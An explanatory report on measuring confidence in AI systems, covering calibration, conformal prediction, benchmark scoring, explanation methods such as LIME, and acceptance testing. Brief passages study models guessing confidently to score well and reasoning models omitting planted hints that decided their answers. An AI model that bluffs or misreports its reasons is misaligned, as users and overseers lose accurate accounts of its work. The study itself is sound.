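Handling all 1,000 disputes would cost $5,400 with the assistant alone and $5,000 with staff alone. With the threshold, the assistant keeps the 600 disputes in the top row and the total cost is $3,200. Its accuracy on those 600 is 95%, compared with 86.5% on all 1,000. A vendor who quotes only the 95% makes the assistant look better than it is, so a buyer should also ask what share of cases it handled.

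The calculation works only if the confidence numbers are calibrated. If the assistant were right on 85% of the disputes in the top row instead of 95%, it would make 90 errors there and the total would rise to $5,600, more than the cost of having staff handle every dispute. A company that sends its staff the 100 least certain disputes only needs numbers that rank the disputes well by how likely the assistant is to be right.

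### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that includes the correct one at a guaranteed rate. For example, a telephone company that uses a classifier to sort messages might want sets that include the correct category at least 90% of the time.

1. The company takes 99 messages whose correct categories it knows and that played no part in training.
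2. For each, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category.
3. It sorts these values and takes the 90th smallest, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Suppose this value is 0.7.
4. For a new message, it keeps every category whose probability is at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.

If the classifier scores a message as 55% roaming fee, 35% duplicate charge and 10% unwanted subscription, the set would contain roaming fee and duplicate charge. Staff could then check just those two.

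The guarantee, called coverage, holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated. It requires only that the 99 messages and the new one are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same population in no particular order. A poor classifier still meets the guarantee, but its sets will be large, and a set that contains every category is useless even though it always includes the correct one.

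Coverage is an average over messages and over possible choices of the 99 examples, so the chance for a particular message can be above or below 90%. If 80% of messages are in one language and 20% mix two, the sets could contain the correct category for 95% of the single-language messages and only 70% of the mixed ones, and overall coverage would still be 90%. A company that needs 90% coverage for both groups can run the procedure separately on each, if it has enough examples. The guarantee also no longer holds when the population changes, for example after a new tariff.

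### How well calibrated recent models are

Language models tend to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, but the size of the error depends heavily on the questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions, but most were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. One likely explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

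The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary the difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and the model must guess their age at death and state the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true chance, so the test doesn't depend on an answer key that could be wrong. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%.

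Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models, although their guesses were only slightly more accurate. This is good evidence that calibration can differ between similarly capable models. It's weaker evidence that reasoning caused the difference, because the two groups also differed in age, size and training.

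A cleaner comparison uses one model at several levels of reasoning effort. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort (0.121). Some of the improvement may have come from more accurate answers rather than better calibration.

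The study reports that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That ranking is based on Brier scores, and Gemini and the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103 to three decimals, so the gap is too small to matter. But five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for a model that guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and nearly all its confidence scores were either close to 25% or above 80%.

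Post-training, which follows the initial stage of teaching a model to predict text, can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues explain that the initial stage's objective pushes token probabilities towards calibration. They reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. But post-training doesn't harm every kind of confidence equally. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that stated confidence is often better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback.

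Developers can also train for calibration directly. Reinforcement learning has little variation to learn from when a model nearly always states the same few percentages. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, before reinforcement learning, teaches the model to use a wide range of values, based on how often its own sampled answers are right. This method improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks. A different method, described in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), led a model to express low confidence in most of its errors without reducing the accuracy of its reasoning.

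Users who don't ask for a percentage have to rely on the model's wording, which is a poor guide. *Humanity's First Exam* reported hedging only for wrong answers, but *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) also covers right ones. Models hedged on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.56. A user who trusted every unhedged answer would accept about three-quarters of the errors. Some questions left out necessary context, such as which person or thing they were about. When the models answered these anyway, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption in only 5.7% of cases.

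Results for the newest models mostly concern whether they decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a factual knowledge test that penalises wrong guesses and lets a model abstain. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The very small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate almost as low, at 8%. A low hallucination rate therefore does not show that a model knows much, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

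### Whether grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because of how people grade them. Most benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score (0.05) than abstaining (0).

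Their remedy is to put the scoring rule in the question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, a model with a chance p of being right should answer when its expected score, p − (1 − p) × L, is above zero, or when p is above L/(1 + L).

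*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature* in April 2026, adds an experiment on 4,326 factual questions. Four models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so the model would rank worse on accuracy alone. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5's average score would rise from 0.05 to 0.28.

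The experiment shows that accuracy scores can penalise a worthwhile improvement, but not how much of the guessing in today's models exists because developers pursued those scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them in an experiment. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. When researchers gave models a moderate reward in training for saying "I don't know", wrong answers fell significantly, and larger models lost little accuracy. So incentives in training affect guessing, at least in the models tested.

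In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account of hallucination. They argue that a transformer, the design behind most language models, only continues patterns in text and cannot detect when it lacks a fact. In their view, rewards can change the output's style, but only an outside system that checks claims against a store of facts can eliminate hallucination. They report that their own checker prevented all false answers in the domains they tested.

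The strong form of this claim doesn't fit the evidence on internal signals. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* describes well-calibrated internal information, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that both stated confidence and confidence based on token probabilities predicted when four models would abstain. A weaker form is more plausible, because a partly accurate signal will leave some errors however well the incentives work. A system could avoid hallucination entirely, as Kalai and colleagues themselves note, if it answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know", but it could answer very few of the questions people ask.

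Another objection is commercial. Wei Xing, an academic writing on the website ScienceAlert, argues that users want a confident answer to any question and that working out whether to answer takes extra computing power. On this view, changing the benchmarks does not alter developers' business incentives.

It is also unclear how well models respond to a stated penalty. The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested ten other models, many of them smaller, and found that their abstention rate barely changed between penalties of 0.1 and 100. The two studies used different models, questions and instructions, so either result may be specific to its set-up.

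Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. Their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, only partly support this. When the researchers applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence, every model's score improved at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. But every score was still below zero, which is what a model would score by never answering. The stated confidence was badly wrong, with ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85, and better decisions about when to answer could not fully make up for that.

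Training may help here too. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for teaching models to follow whatever threshold the user states. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

### How the measurement goes wrong

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Version B of the billing assistant had an ECE of 0.42 because its scores of 0.5 and 0.6 were in separate bins. If the evaluator uses five equal bins, with one running from just above 0.4 up to and including 0.6, all 100 answers fall in that bin. Average confidence is then 0.58 and accuracy is 0.80, so ECE drops to 0.22 because the overconfidence on the wrong answers cancels part of the underconfidence on the right ones.

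Small bins cause the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 80% confidence, it will often get seven or nine right instead of eight, and the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin will average about 0.10. A small test can therefore make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

Published calibration errors also differ in their bins and formulas. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins, while Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count more. A buyer can meaningfully compare two calibration errors only if they come from the same formula, bins and questions.

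Errors in the answer key make models look overconfident. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence, but the answer key is wrong for 30% of the questions. If the grader marks every correct answer to those questions as an error, measured accuracy falls to 63%, and the model appears overconfident by 27 points even though it is perfectly calibrated.

Wrong answer keys could inflate the calibration error measured on Humanity's Last Exam. According to the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research group FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 45.9% on the exam, with a calibration error of 50 points. Even if 30% of the whole answer key were wrong, the model's true accuracy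 would be only about 66%, assuming it did equally well on the questions with wrong keys. Wrong keys could explain perhaps 20 of the 50 points, and the model would still be substantially overconfident.

Grading errors can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Kalai and colleagues warn that when another model does the grading, it may mark a confident but wrong guess as correct.

Calibration scores also depend on how refusals are counted. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions. But in one category, which asked for specific words from well-known books, most refusals were about copyright, so the score treats a policy on quoting books as uncertainty about the answer. Stated confidence can also change with the wording of the request, so a calibration result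 should include the exact prompt.

Calibration over a whole test can hide large errors within groups. Suppose the loan classifier reports 80% confidence for 1,000 applicants and is right about 800 of them, which gives an ECE of 0. It could be right for 85% of the 800 applicants with salaried jobs and only 60% of the 200 who are self-employed. A loan officer who relied on the 80% would overestimate its accuracy for self-employed applicants by 20 percentage points. To detect this, the bank must calculate calibration separately for each group, and small groups have the same problem as small bins.

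Calibration can also fail after a distribution shift. If applicants with a 90% score repaid 90% of the time in a boom, the rate might drop to 80% in a recession. The scores may still rank applicants correctly. In that case, the bank can keep using them to choose whom to check first, but has to recalibrate them before using them to set interest rates.

Recalibration needs recent outcomes, which arrive slowly and only for people the bank approved. A score can therefore be well calibrated for past borrowers but quite wrong for applicants of the kind the bank has always rejected. The bank can't detect this error from its own records unless it lends to some of those applicants.

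## Testing confidence as certainty about an explanation

A calibrated score can show a bank how often similar applicants repay, but not whether the reasons the bank gives a rejected applicant are the real ones. Researchers have tested this explanation confidence much less than prediction confidence, partly because they rarely have a model's true reasons to compare an explanation with. Surveys of the field also use "confidence" in several ways.

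### What surveys of explanation methods mean by confidence

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews papers from twelve large conferences between 2014 and 2020 on explaining machine-learning models. It lists twelve properties of a good explanation. One is confidence, which covers both a confidence measure for the model's prediction and the truthfulness or likelihood of the explanation itself.

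Nauta and colleagues included 361 papers, 312 of which introduced an explanation method. Only two of the 361 tested the confidence information they provided. Schwab and Karlen attached uncertainty estimates to feature scores and compared them with the change in output when they masked features. Ghalwash and colleagues compared uncertainty thresholds with a classifier's accuracy, which seems closer to a test of prediction confidence and would leave only one paper that tested explanation confidence. Nauta and colleagues also note that some researchers doubt that reporting confidence in an explanation would help, because people are bad at estimating probabilities.

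Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe confidence as "a generalization of robustness and stability" that evaluators should assess in any model meant to be reliable. On this definition, confidence depends on whether results stay the same when something changes, and it need not be a probability. The same list of goals describes trustworthiness as "the confidence of whether a model will act as intended", where confidence means an expectation about the model's behaviour.

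*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) uses the word "certainty". In its main example, researchers measured the certainty of an explanation by the gap between the system's prediction confidence for one category and for the others. This measure merges the two facets. A number calculated from prediction confidence can be high even when the explanation is wrong, because the calculation does not compare the explanation with the model's reasons.

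In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) list the model's certainty about its prediction and the explanation method's certainty about its explanation as separate properties. They add that there are no proven ways to compute either.

### How LIME explains one decision

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, can explain any classifier without access to its internals. It builds a local surrogate, which is a simple model that imitates the complicated one for inputs close to the one in question. For a loan application, it works roughly like this:

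1. LIME creates many variants of the application by changing its features at random.
2. It runs the classifier on each variant and records the probability of "likely to repay".
3. It gives each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the real application and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Close variants therefore count more.
4. It selects a few features, so that a person can take in the result.
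5. It fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs by minimising the sum over variants of weight × (classifier's output − formula's output)².

The formula's coefficients are the feature attributions. If income has a coefficient of 0.30, raising income by one unit on the scale LIME uses adds 0.30 to the formula's output.

Papers on LIME call the variants perturbations, but these differ from the perturbations in a robustness test because they don't need correct labels. LIME is only meant to imitate the classifier, including its mistakes.

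The attributions vary because each run draws new variants. The classifier always gives the same output for the same application, but each run fits the formula to a different sample of the classifier's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting the variants made LIME fairly robust to this noise. However, *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) later showed a case in which LIME gave contradictory attributions for the same criminal defendant with 100 variants and with 2,000.

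Drawing more variants reduces this noise but can't fix a formula of the wrong shape. Suppose the loan classifier gives its highest score to applicants who ask for about £10,000 and lower scores to those who ask for much more or much less. For someone who asks for £10,000, the best straight line is nearly flat, so LIME gives the amount requested a weight close to zero. A reader would conclude that the amount hardly matters, although a large change in either direction would lower the score. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful when the classifier's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result.

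### A confident prediction with an uncertain explanation

Suppose the loan classifier gives an applicant a 0.95 chance of repaying, and the bank runs LIME five times to find out how much income contributed. The weights on income are 0.30, 0.02, −0.10, 0.25 and 0.05. Their mean is 0.10 and their standard deviation is 0.17.

A 95% confidence interval for the average weight, calculated from these five runs, goes from about −0.1 to 0.3, so the bank can't tell from them whether a higher income raised or lowered this applicant's score. The 0.95 doesn't help, because it was the same in all five runs.

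If the bank did 100 runs and the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the interval would narrow to between about 0.07 and 0.13, and the bank could be fairly sure that LIME's average weight is positive. But if the weights follow a bell curve, a loan officer who looked at a single run would still see a negative weight more than a quarter of the time. The bank should therefore show the average, or draw enough variants in each run that the runs give similar weights.

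The reverse can also happen. Suppose a small lender calculates the chance of repayment with a fixed formula, in which each feature runs from 0 to 1:

chance of repayment = 0.40 + 0.30 × income − 0.25 × debt + 0.05 × years in job

An applicant with 0.8 for income, 0.4 for debt and 0.2 for years in the job gets 0.40 + 0.24 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.55. The prediction is little better than a coin toss, but the lender knows exactly how the formula produced it.

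Even here, an attribution needs a point of comparison. Income adds 0.24 compared with an income of zero, but only 0.06 compared with an average applicant's income of 0.6. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that a higher income causes people to repay, because they explain the formula's output and not the borrower's behavior.

### Repeating the explanation

The simplest test of explanation confidence is to run the explanation method many times on the same input and count how often each feature appears in the explanation. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, did this with artificial data so they would know which features mattered. Three of the data's eight features sorted cases into six groups, and each group had its own set of three features that determined the label. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision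 trees, and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group.

For several groups, LIME mostly chose the features that sorted cases into groups and missed the ones that mattered within the group. A tester who checked only how often the same features came up could have mistaken this for a well-supported explanation. In one of these groups, LIME found the right features once the researchers drew its variants from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide.

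The sorting features do affect the output when the variants are spread widely enough to cross from one group to another, so LIME's original choice was not simply an error. It applied to a larger neighbourhood. Anyone reporting a LIME explanation should therefore give the size of the neighbourhood as well as the number of runs.

Zhang and colleagues then applied LIME to a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They call the explanations trustworthy because LIME kept choosing the same features, including race and age, over repeated runs and for both defendants they examined. This consistency is not enough, because their own artificial data show that a consistent method can miss the features that matter.

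### Putting an interval around each weight

Slack and colleagues developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and SHAP that give a range for each weight after a single run. SHAP is another common attribution method, which uses game theory to divide the output among the features. The new versions treat each weight as an unknown quantity, start from a vague assumption about its value and update it with the classifier's outputs on the variants. They produce a 95% credible interval, which should contain the true weight with 95% probability if the method's assumptions hold.

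The test was to calculate the intervals from 100 variants and check how often they contained the true weight. BayesLIME's intervals contained it 96.9% of the time on a set of German loan applications and between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time across all the datasets. BayesSHAP's intervals contained it 89.6% of the time on the loan applications and between 87.9% and 98.4% of the time across all the datasets.

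These are good results, but "true" here means only the weights that the same method produced with 10,000 variants, because nobody knew the classifiers' real reasons. The test shows that the intervals predict the weights LIME or SHAP would give with much more computing, but not that those weights are correct. In the earlier example, enough variants would shrink the interval for the weight of the sum requested to almost nothing, but it would still be centred on a misleading value near zero.

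For this reason, Slack and colleagues also estimate how badly the linear formula fits the classifier's outputs. This second kind of uncertainty does not disappear as the number of variants grows. A bank should ask for it alongside the interval, because the interval can be narrow even when the formula fits poorly.

The intervals are still useful for deciding how much computation to use. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many variants, and the number needed depends on the input. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 variants at the loosest precision, and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. If the same number of variants is used for every applicant, some will therefore get a much less certain explanation than others.

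A study with 31 people offers weaker evidence. The researchers hid the parts of handwritten digits that each method ranked as most important, then asked people to name the digit. People made mistakes on 30.7% of the images when BayesLIME had chosen the parts and 25.7% when ordinary LIME had. This shows that BayesLIME picked parts that people need to recognize the digit, but the classifier might have relied on other parts.

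### Comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour

Faithfulness tests check whether an explanation matches what the model does. In a deletion test, the tester removes or replaces a feature and measures how the output changes. Suppose an attribution for a rejected applicant gives existing debt the highest score and postcode a score near zero. Replacing the debt with a typical figure lowers the predicted probability of default only from 0.90 to 0.88, but replacing the postcode instead lowers it to 0.50. The attribution is therefore wrong about this classifier, even if repeated runs produce the same one.

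Deletion can also mislead. Replacing one value may create an application unlike any the classifier was trained on, such as one from someone with no income and a large mortgage, and the classifier's output may then be arbitrary. Replacing a feature may also change the output little if another feature carries the same information, as when an application lists both monthly and annual income. Some researchers retrain the model without the deleted features, but Nauta and colleagues point out that this no longer tests the original model.

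An evaluator can also test explanation confidence directly by explaining a model whose reasons are already known, such as the small lender's formula. The evaluator could produce 1,000 attributions with 95% intervals for models with known weights and count how many intervals contain the correct value. If only 700 do, the stated confidence is too high. The main weakness is that models simple enough to have known weights are also the easiest to explain, so the explanation method will probably do worse on a real classifier. Artificial data like Zhang and colleagues' allow harder tests, provided the model is accurate enough to have learned the intended pattern.

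A quick first check is to scramble the model's internal numbers and explain it again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned. This catches some serious failures. Research that Nauta and colleagues cite found that some heatmaps, meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on, closely resembled the output of a program that only traces edges. But passing the check is weak evidence that an explanation is right, because a wrong explanation can also change when the model does.

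Two other comparisons are easy to mistake for faithfulness tests. One is how often the surrogate and the model give the same output, but they can agree on every case for different reasons, just as two loan officers can reject the same applicants on different grounds. The other is whether a person finds the explanation sensible.

How plausible an explanation looks is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. According to LIME, it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". This explanation looked absurd but seems to have been correct, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A reviewer who rejected the explanation as implausible would have missed a serious fault in the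 classifier.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

In February 2026, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) proposed an Explanation Reliability Index in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* They use "reliability" to mean that an explanation stays much the same under small, ordinary changes, which is closer to robustness than to failure-free operation. The index is based on four axioms:

- **Small changes to the input:** a little noise in the data should change the explanation only a little.
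- **Redundant features:** if two features carry the same information, merging them should not alter the explanation.
- **Changes to the model:** when retraining barely alters the model, the explanation should barely alter too.
- **Changes in the population:** a mild distribution shift should have little effect on the average explanation.

The axiom on redundancy addresses a common problem, which is that a method can split one feature's attribution between duplicates. Suppose income has an attribution of 0.40 and debt has 0.30. If the bank adds monthly income to a form that already asks for annual income, the method may give each version 0.20, and debt then appears to be the main reason.

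For each kind of change, the tester measures the drift, which is the average distance between the explanations before and after the change. The score is 1/(1 + drift), so a drift of 0 gives a score of 1 and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. For sequences such as hourly electricity demand, an additional score compares the explanations for neighbouring points in time.

The score depends on the units of the attributions. If a method reports the same attributions as percentages instead of fractions, an ordinary distance grows a hundredfold, and a score of 0.8 falls to about 0.04. Sengupta and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed little when they used other distance measures, but a single score is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the distance measure and the scale of the attributions.

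They tested several methods on brain recordings, activity-recognition data and Norwegian electricity demand, and concluded that widely used ones often fail. On the electricity data, for example, integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, had a drift of 0.9993 under redundancy, which gives a score of 0.50. It was much steadier over time on the brain recordings, scoring 0.98.

The published figures need careful interpretation. One drift for SHAP is −0.29, but an average distance cannot be negative. MCIR, a method that allows for dependence between features, has a drift of exactly zero throughout, but this is true by construction and is not an experimental finding. On the electricity data, random attributions had a drift over time of 0.0061, which gives a score of 0.99, while integrated gradients scored 0.51. Because the measure ranked random numbers above a real explanation, it is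 not yet a safe basis for choosing a method.

Another experiment shows that, even if all the figures were sound, a high stability score would not mean that an explanation had identified predictive features. An explanation that was the same for every input got a perfect score of 1.00 for stability over time, although the features it ranked highest were useless for predicting the outcome. An explanation based on the model's gradients scored only 0.21, but its top features accounted for about 87% of the variation in the outcome.

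### Why stability and truth can come apart

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability in their sense is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The constant explanation proves that reliability is not sufficient. It is less clear that reliability is necessary, because the reasons for some models' outputs do change abruptly.

Suppose a loan classifier scores applicants with less than two years in their job by their debt, and everyone else by their income. Two applicants are identical except that one has been in the job for 23 months and the other for 24. Both get a score of 0.95. A correct explanation gives debt as the main reason for the first score and income for the second. A stability test would record a large change in the explanation after a tiny change in the input.

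Nauta and colleagues report that a common safeguard is to check that the output stayed the same before comparing explanations. This check would not help here because both scores are 0.95. Smoothing the explanations would make them more stable, but both applicants would then get an explanation that mixes debt and income, which would be wrong for each.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that unstable models should not produce trustworthy interpretations. This is reasonable advice if it means that a bank should hesitate to use an unstable classifier. But the bank needs an accurate explanation of the classifier to discover the problem.

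A tester can narrow down the cause of an unstable explanation:

1. Explain the same application several times. Any variation comes from the explanation method because the classifier has not changed.
2. Explain a slightly different application several times and compare the averages. A difference larger than the variation between runs needs another cause.
3. Change the features named in each explanation and watch the output. If debt matters for one applicant and income for the other, the classifier itself is unstable.

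Slack and colleagues measured stability by finding the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were 53% more stable on average than LIME and SHAP, though BayesSHAP showed no significant improvement on the German loan applications. Since both versions explain the same classifiers, the gain probably comes from less noise in the method. It does not show that the explanations became more faithful.

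### Models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answers. If the billing assistant refuses a refund, it might write that the charge is more than 30 days old. This explanation is generated text, like the answer, though it reads like a report of how the assistant reached its decision. The way developers train a model to write explanations may do nothing to make them match how it reaches its answers.

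*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used a medical system whose steps are unusually easy to follow. One part examines a chest X-ray and predicts a finding, such as pneumonia. Another part then writes an explanation based on the image and the prediction. It learned to do this from sentences in radiologists' reports, so it imitates both the reasons radiologists give and the degree of certainty they express. A word like "likely" in its explanation reflects how radiologists write about such findings and is not an estimate of the chance that the explanation is true.

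Testers can check a stated reason by planting an influence and seeing whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are old, and planted hints are only one kind of influence, so these rates should not be applied to current models or to ordinary answers. But they show that fluent written reasoning can leave out something that decided the answer.

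A company can run a similar test on its own assistant by changing the fact that the assistant gives as its reason. Suppose the assistant refuses 200 refunds and cites the age of the charge each time. The company resubmits the 200 cases, changing only the date to a recent one, and the assistant grants 150 of them. The date was therefore decisive in about 75% of cases. If the assistant had reported being 95% sure that the date was its reason, the company would need to explain the gap between the two figures.

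The other 50 explanations may still be true. Some customers may have been ineligible on two grounds, so removing one left the other. The company could check this by changing both facts in those cases. It should also rerun some of the original cases unchanged, since a language model sometimes gives a different decision on the same case by chance.

### How sure the user becomes

An explanation also affects how sure people are, which is another sense of confidence. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define trust as a user's "perceived confidence in a system's competence". This confidence is the user's, and it can rise even if the model and the quality of the explanation stay the same.

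Kayser and colleagues studied this with 85 doctors and medical students, who each looked at 80 chest X-rays. The system suggested one finding for each image, and about 70% of its suggestions were correct. Participants saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a written one, 20 with a heatmap and 20 with both. They marked each finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present", so their answers also recorded how sure they were. Three radiologists separately rated how much of the information in each explanation was medically correct.

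Written explanations alone led people to rely on the system too much. Adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful kind of explanation. The same image classifier made the suggestions in all four conditions, so better predictions can't account for the difference.

The effect also depended on whether the suggestion and its explanation were right. In one example, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave explanations that the radiologists rated highly, and participants tended to agree with the mistake. In another, the system was right but its explanations were poor, and participants did worse than with no explanation.

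The radiologists rated the explanations on medical grounds, so their ratings don't measure faithfulness. An explanation could get the top rating by describing a real shadow on the lung that had no influence on the system's suggestion. The three answers also combine certainty about the finding with agreement with the system. A hospital could check whether its doctors were too sure by counting how often the finding was really there when they answered "definitely present", with and without explanations. This would test the doctors' calibration in the same way as a model's.

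### Naming the event behind each figure

A percentage is ambiguous unless the reader knows which event it refers to. The table shows figures a bank might have for one loan classifier, any of which someone could call "confidence".

| Figure | Event | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier gives "likely to repay" 0.95 | This applicant repays | Repayment records for applicants with similar scores |
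| LIME selects debt in 98 of 100 runs | Another run with the same settings selects debt | More runs |
| The 95% interval for income's weight is 0.02 to 0.18 | LIME's weight would be in this range with a very large number of variants | A run with 10,000 variants |
| Replacing debt with a typical figure reverses 80% of the rejections blamed on debt | The label changes when only the debt changes | The same replacement on new applications |
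| The loan officer is 90% sure | This applicant repays, in the officer's opinion | Results of the officer's earlier judgements |

These figures are not interchangeable. A vendor who advertises "explanations with 95% confidence" could mean the figure in any of the first three rows, or something else. A bank could check a more specific claim, such as "For each weight, we give a range that, 95% of the time, contains the weight LIME produces with 10,000 variants, measured on 500 loan applications." The vendor would need a separate faithfulness test to claim that debt was the reason for a rejection.

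## Deciding how far the test results support the claim

A vendor can say exactly which event a percentage refers to and still have tested too few cases to support it. Statistical confidence describes how well an evaluator's finite set of results supports a claim about future use, whereas prediction confidence is an estimate for a single answer.

Uncertainty about a classifier's accuracy is easy to confuse with the classifier's own reported confidence. *EXPLAINABOARD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) presents a leaderboard for language software with two functions under the heading "Reliability", though neither measures reliability in the engineering sense. One draws 95% confidence intervals around accuracy scores by resampling the test examples, and the other plots calibration. A larger test narrows the intervals but doesn't correct poor calibration. Suppose the loan classifier is right on 85%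 of 400 test applications and always reports 95% confidence. The interval for its accuracy runs from about 81.5% to 88.5%. With 40,000 applications the interval would be ten times narrower, but the classifier would still be overconfident by about ten points.

### An acceptance rule for the billing assistant

In Zhao's illustrative rule, a company accepts a billing assistant only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. A serious failure is one rated level three or higher on the severity scale. The bound is one-sided because the company only needs to know how high the failure rate could be.

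The smallest test that can satisfy this rule is one with no failures. If the true failure rate were exactly 2.5%, the chance of n independent conversations without a serious failure would be 0.975ⁿ. The rule requires this chance to be at most 5%. The chance is 5.04% for 118 conversations and 4.92% for 119, so the company needs at least 119 conversations.

If the company allows one failure, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

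0.975ⁿ + n × 0.025 × 0.975ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 188. The same method gives 250 conversations for two failures.

| Serious failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% |

The shortest test takes the least work, but it would reject a good assistant most of the time. The company also has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 119 conversations but extends the test to 188 after one failure, an assistant with a true failure rate of 2.5% has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

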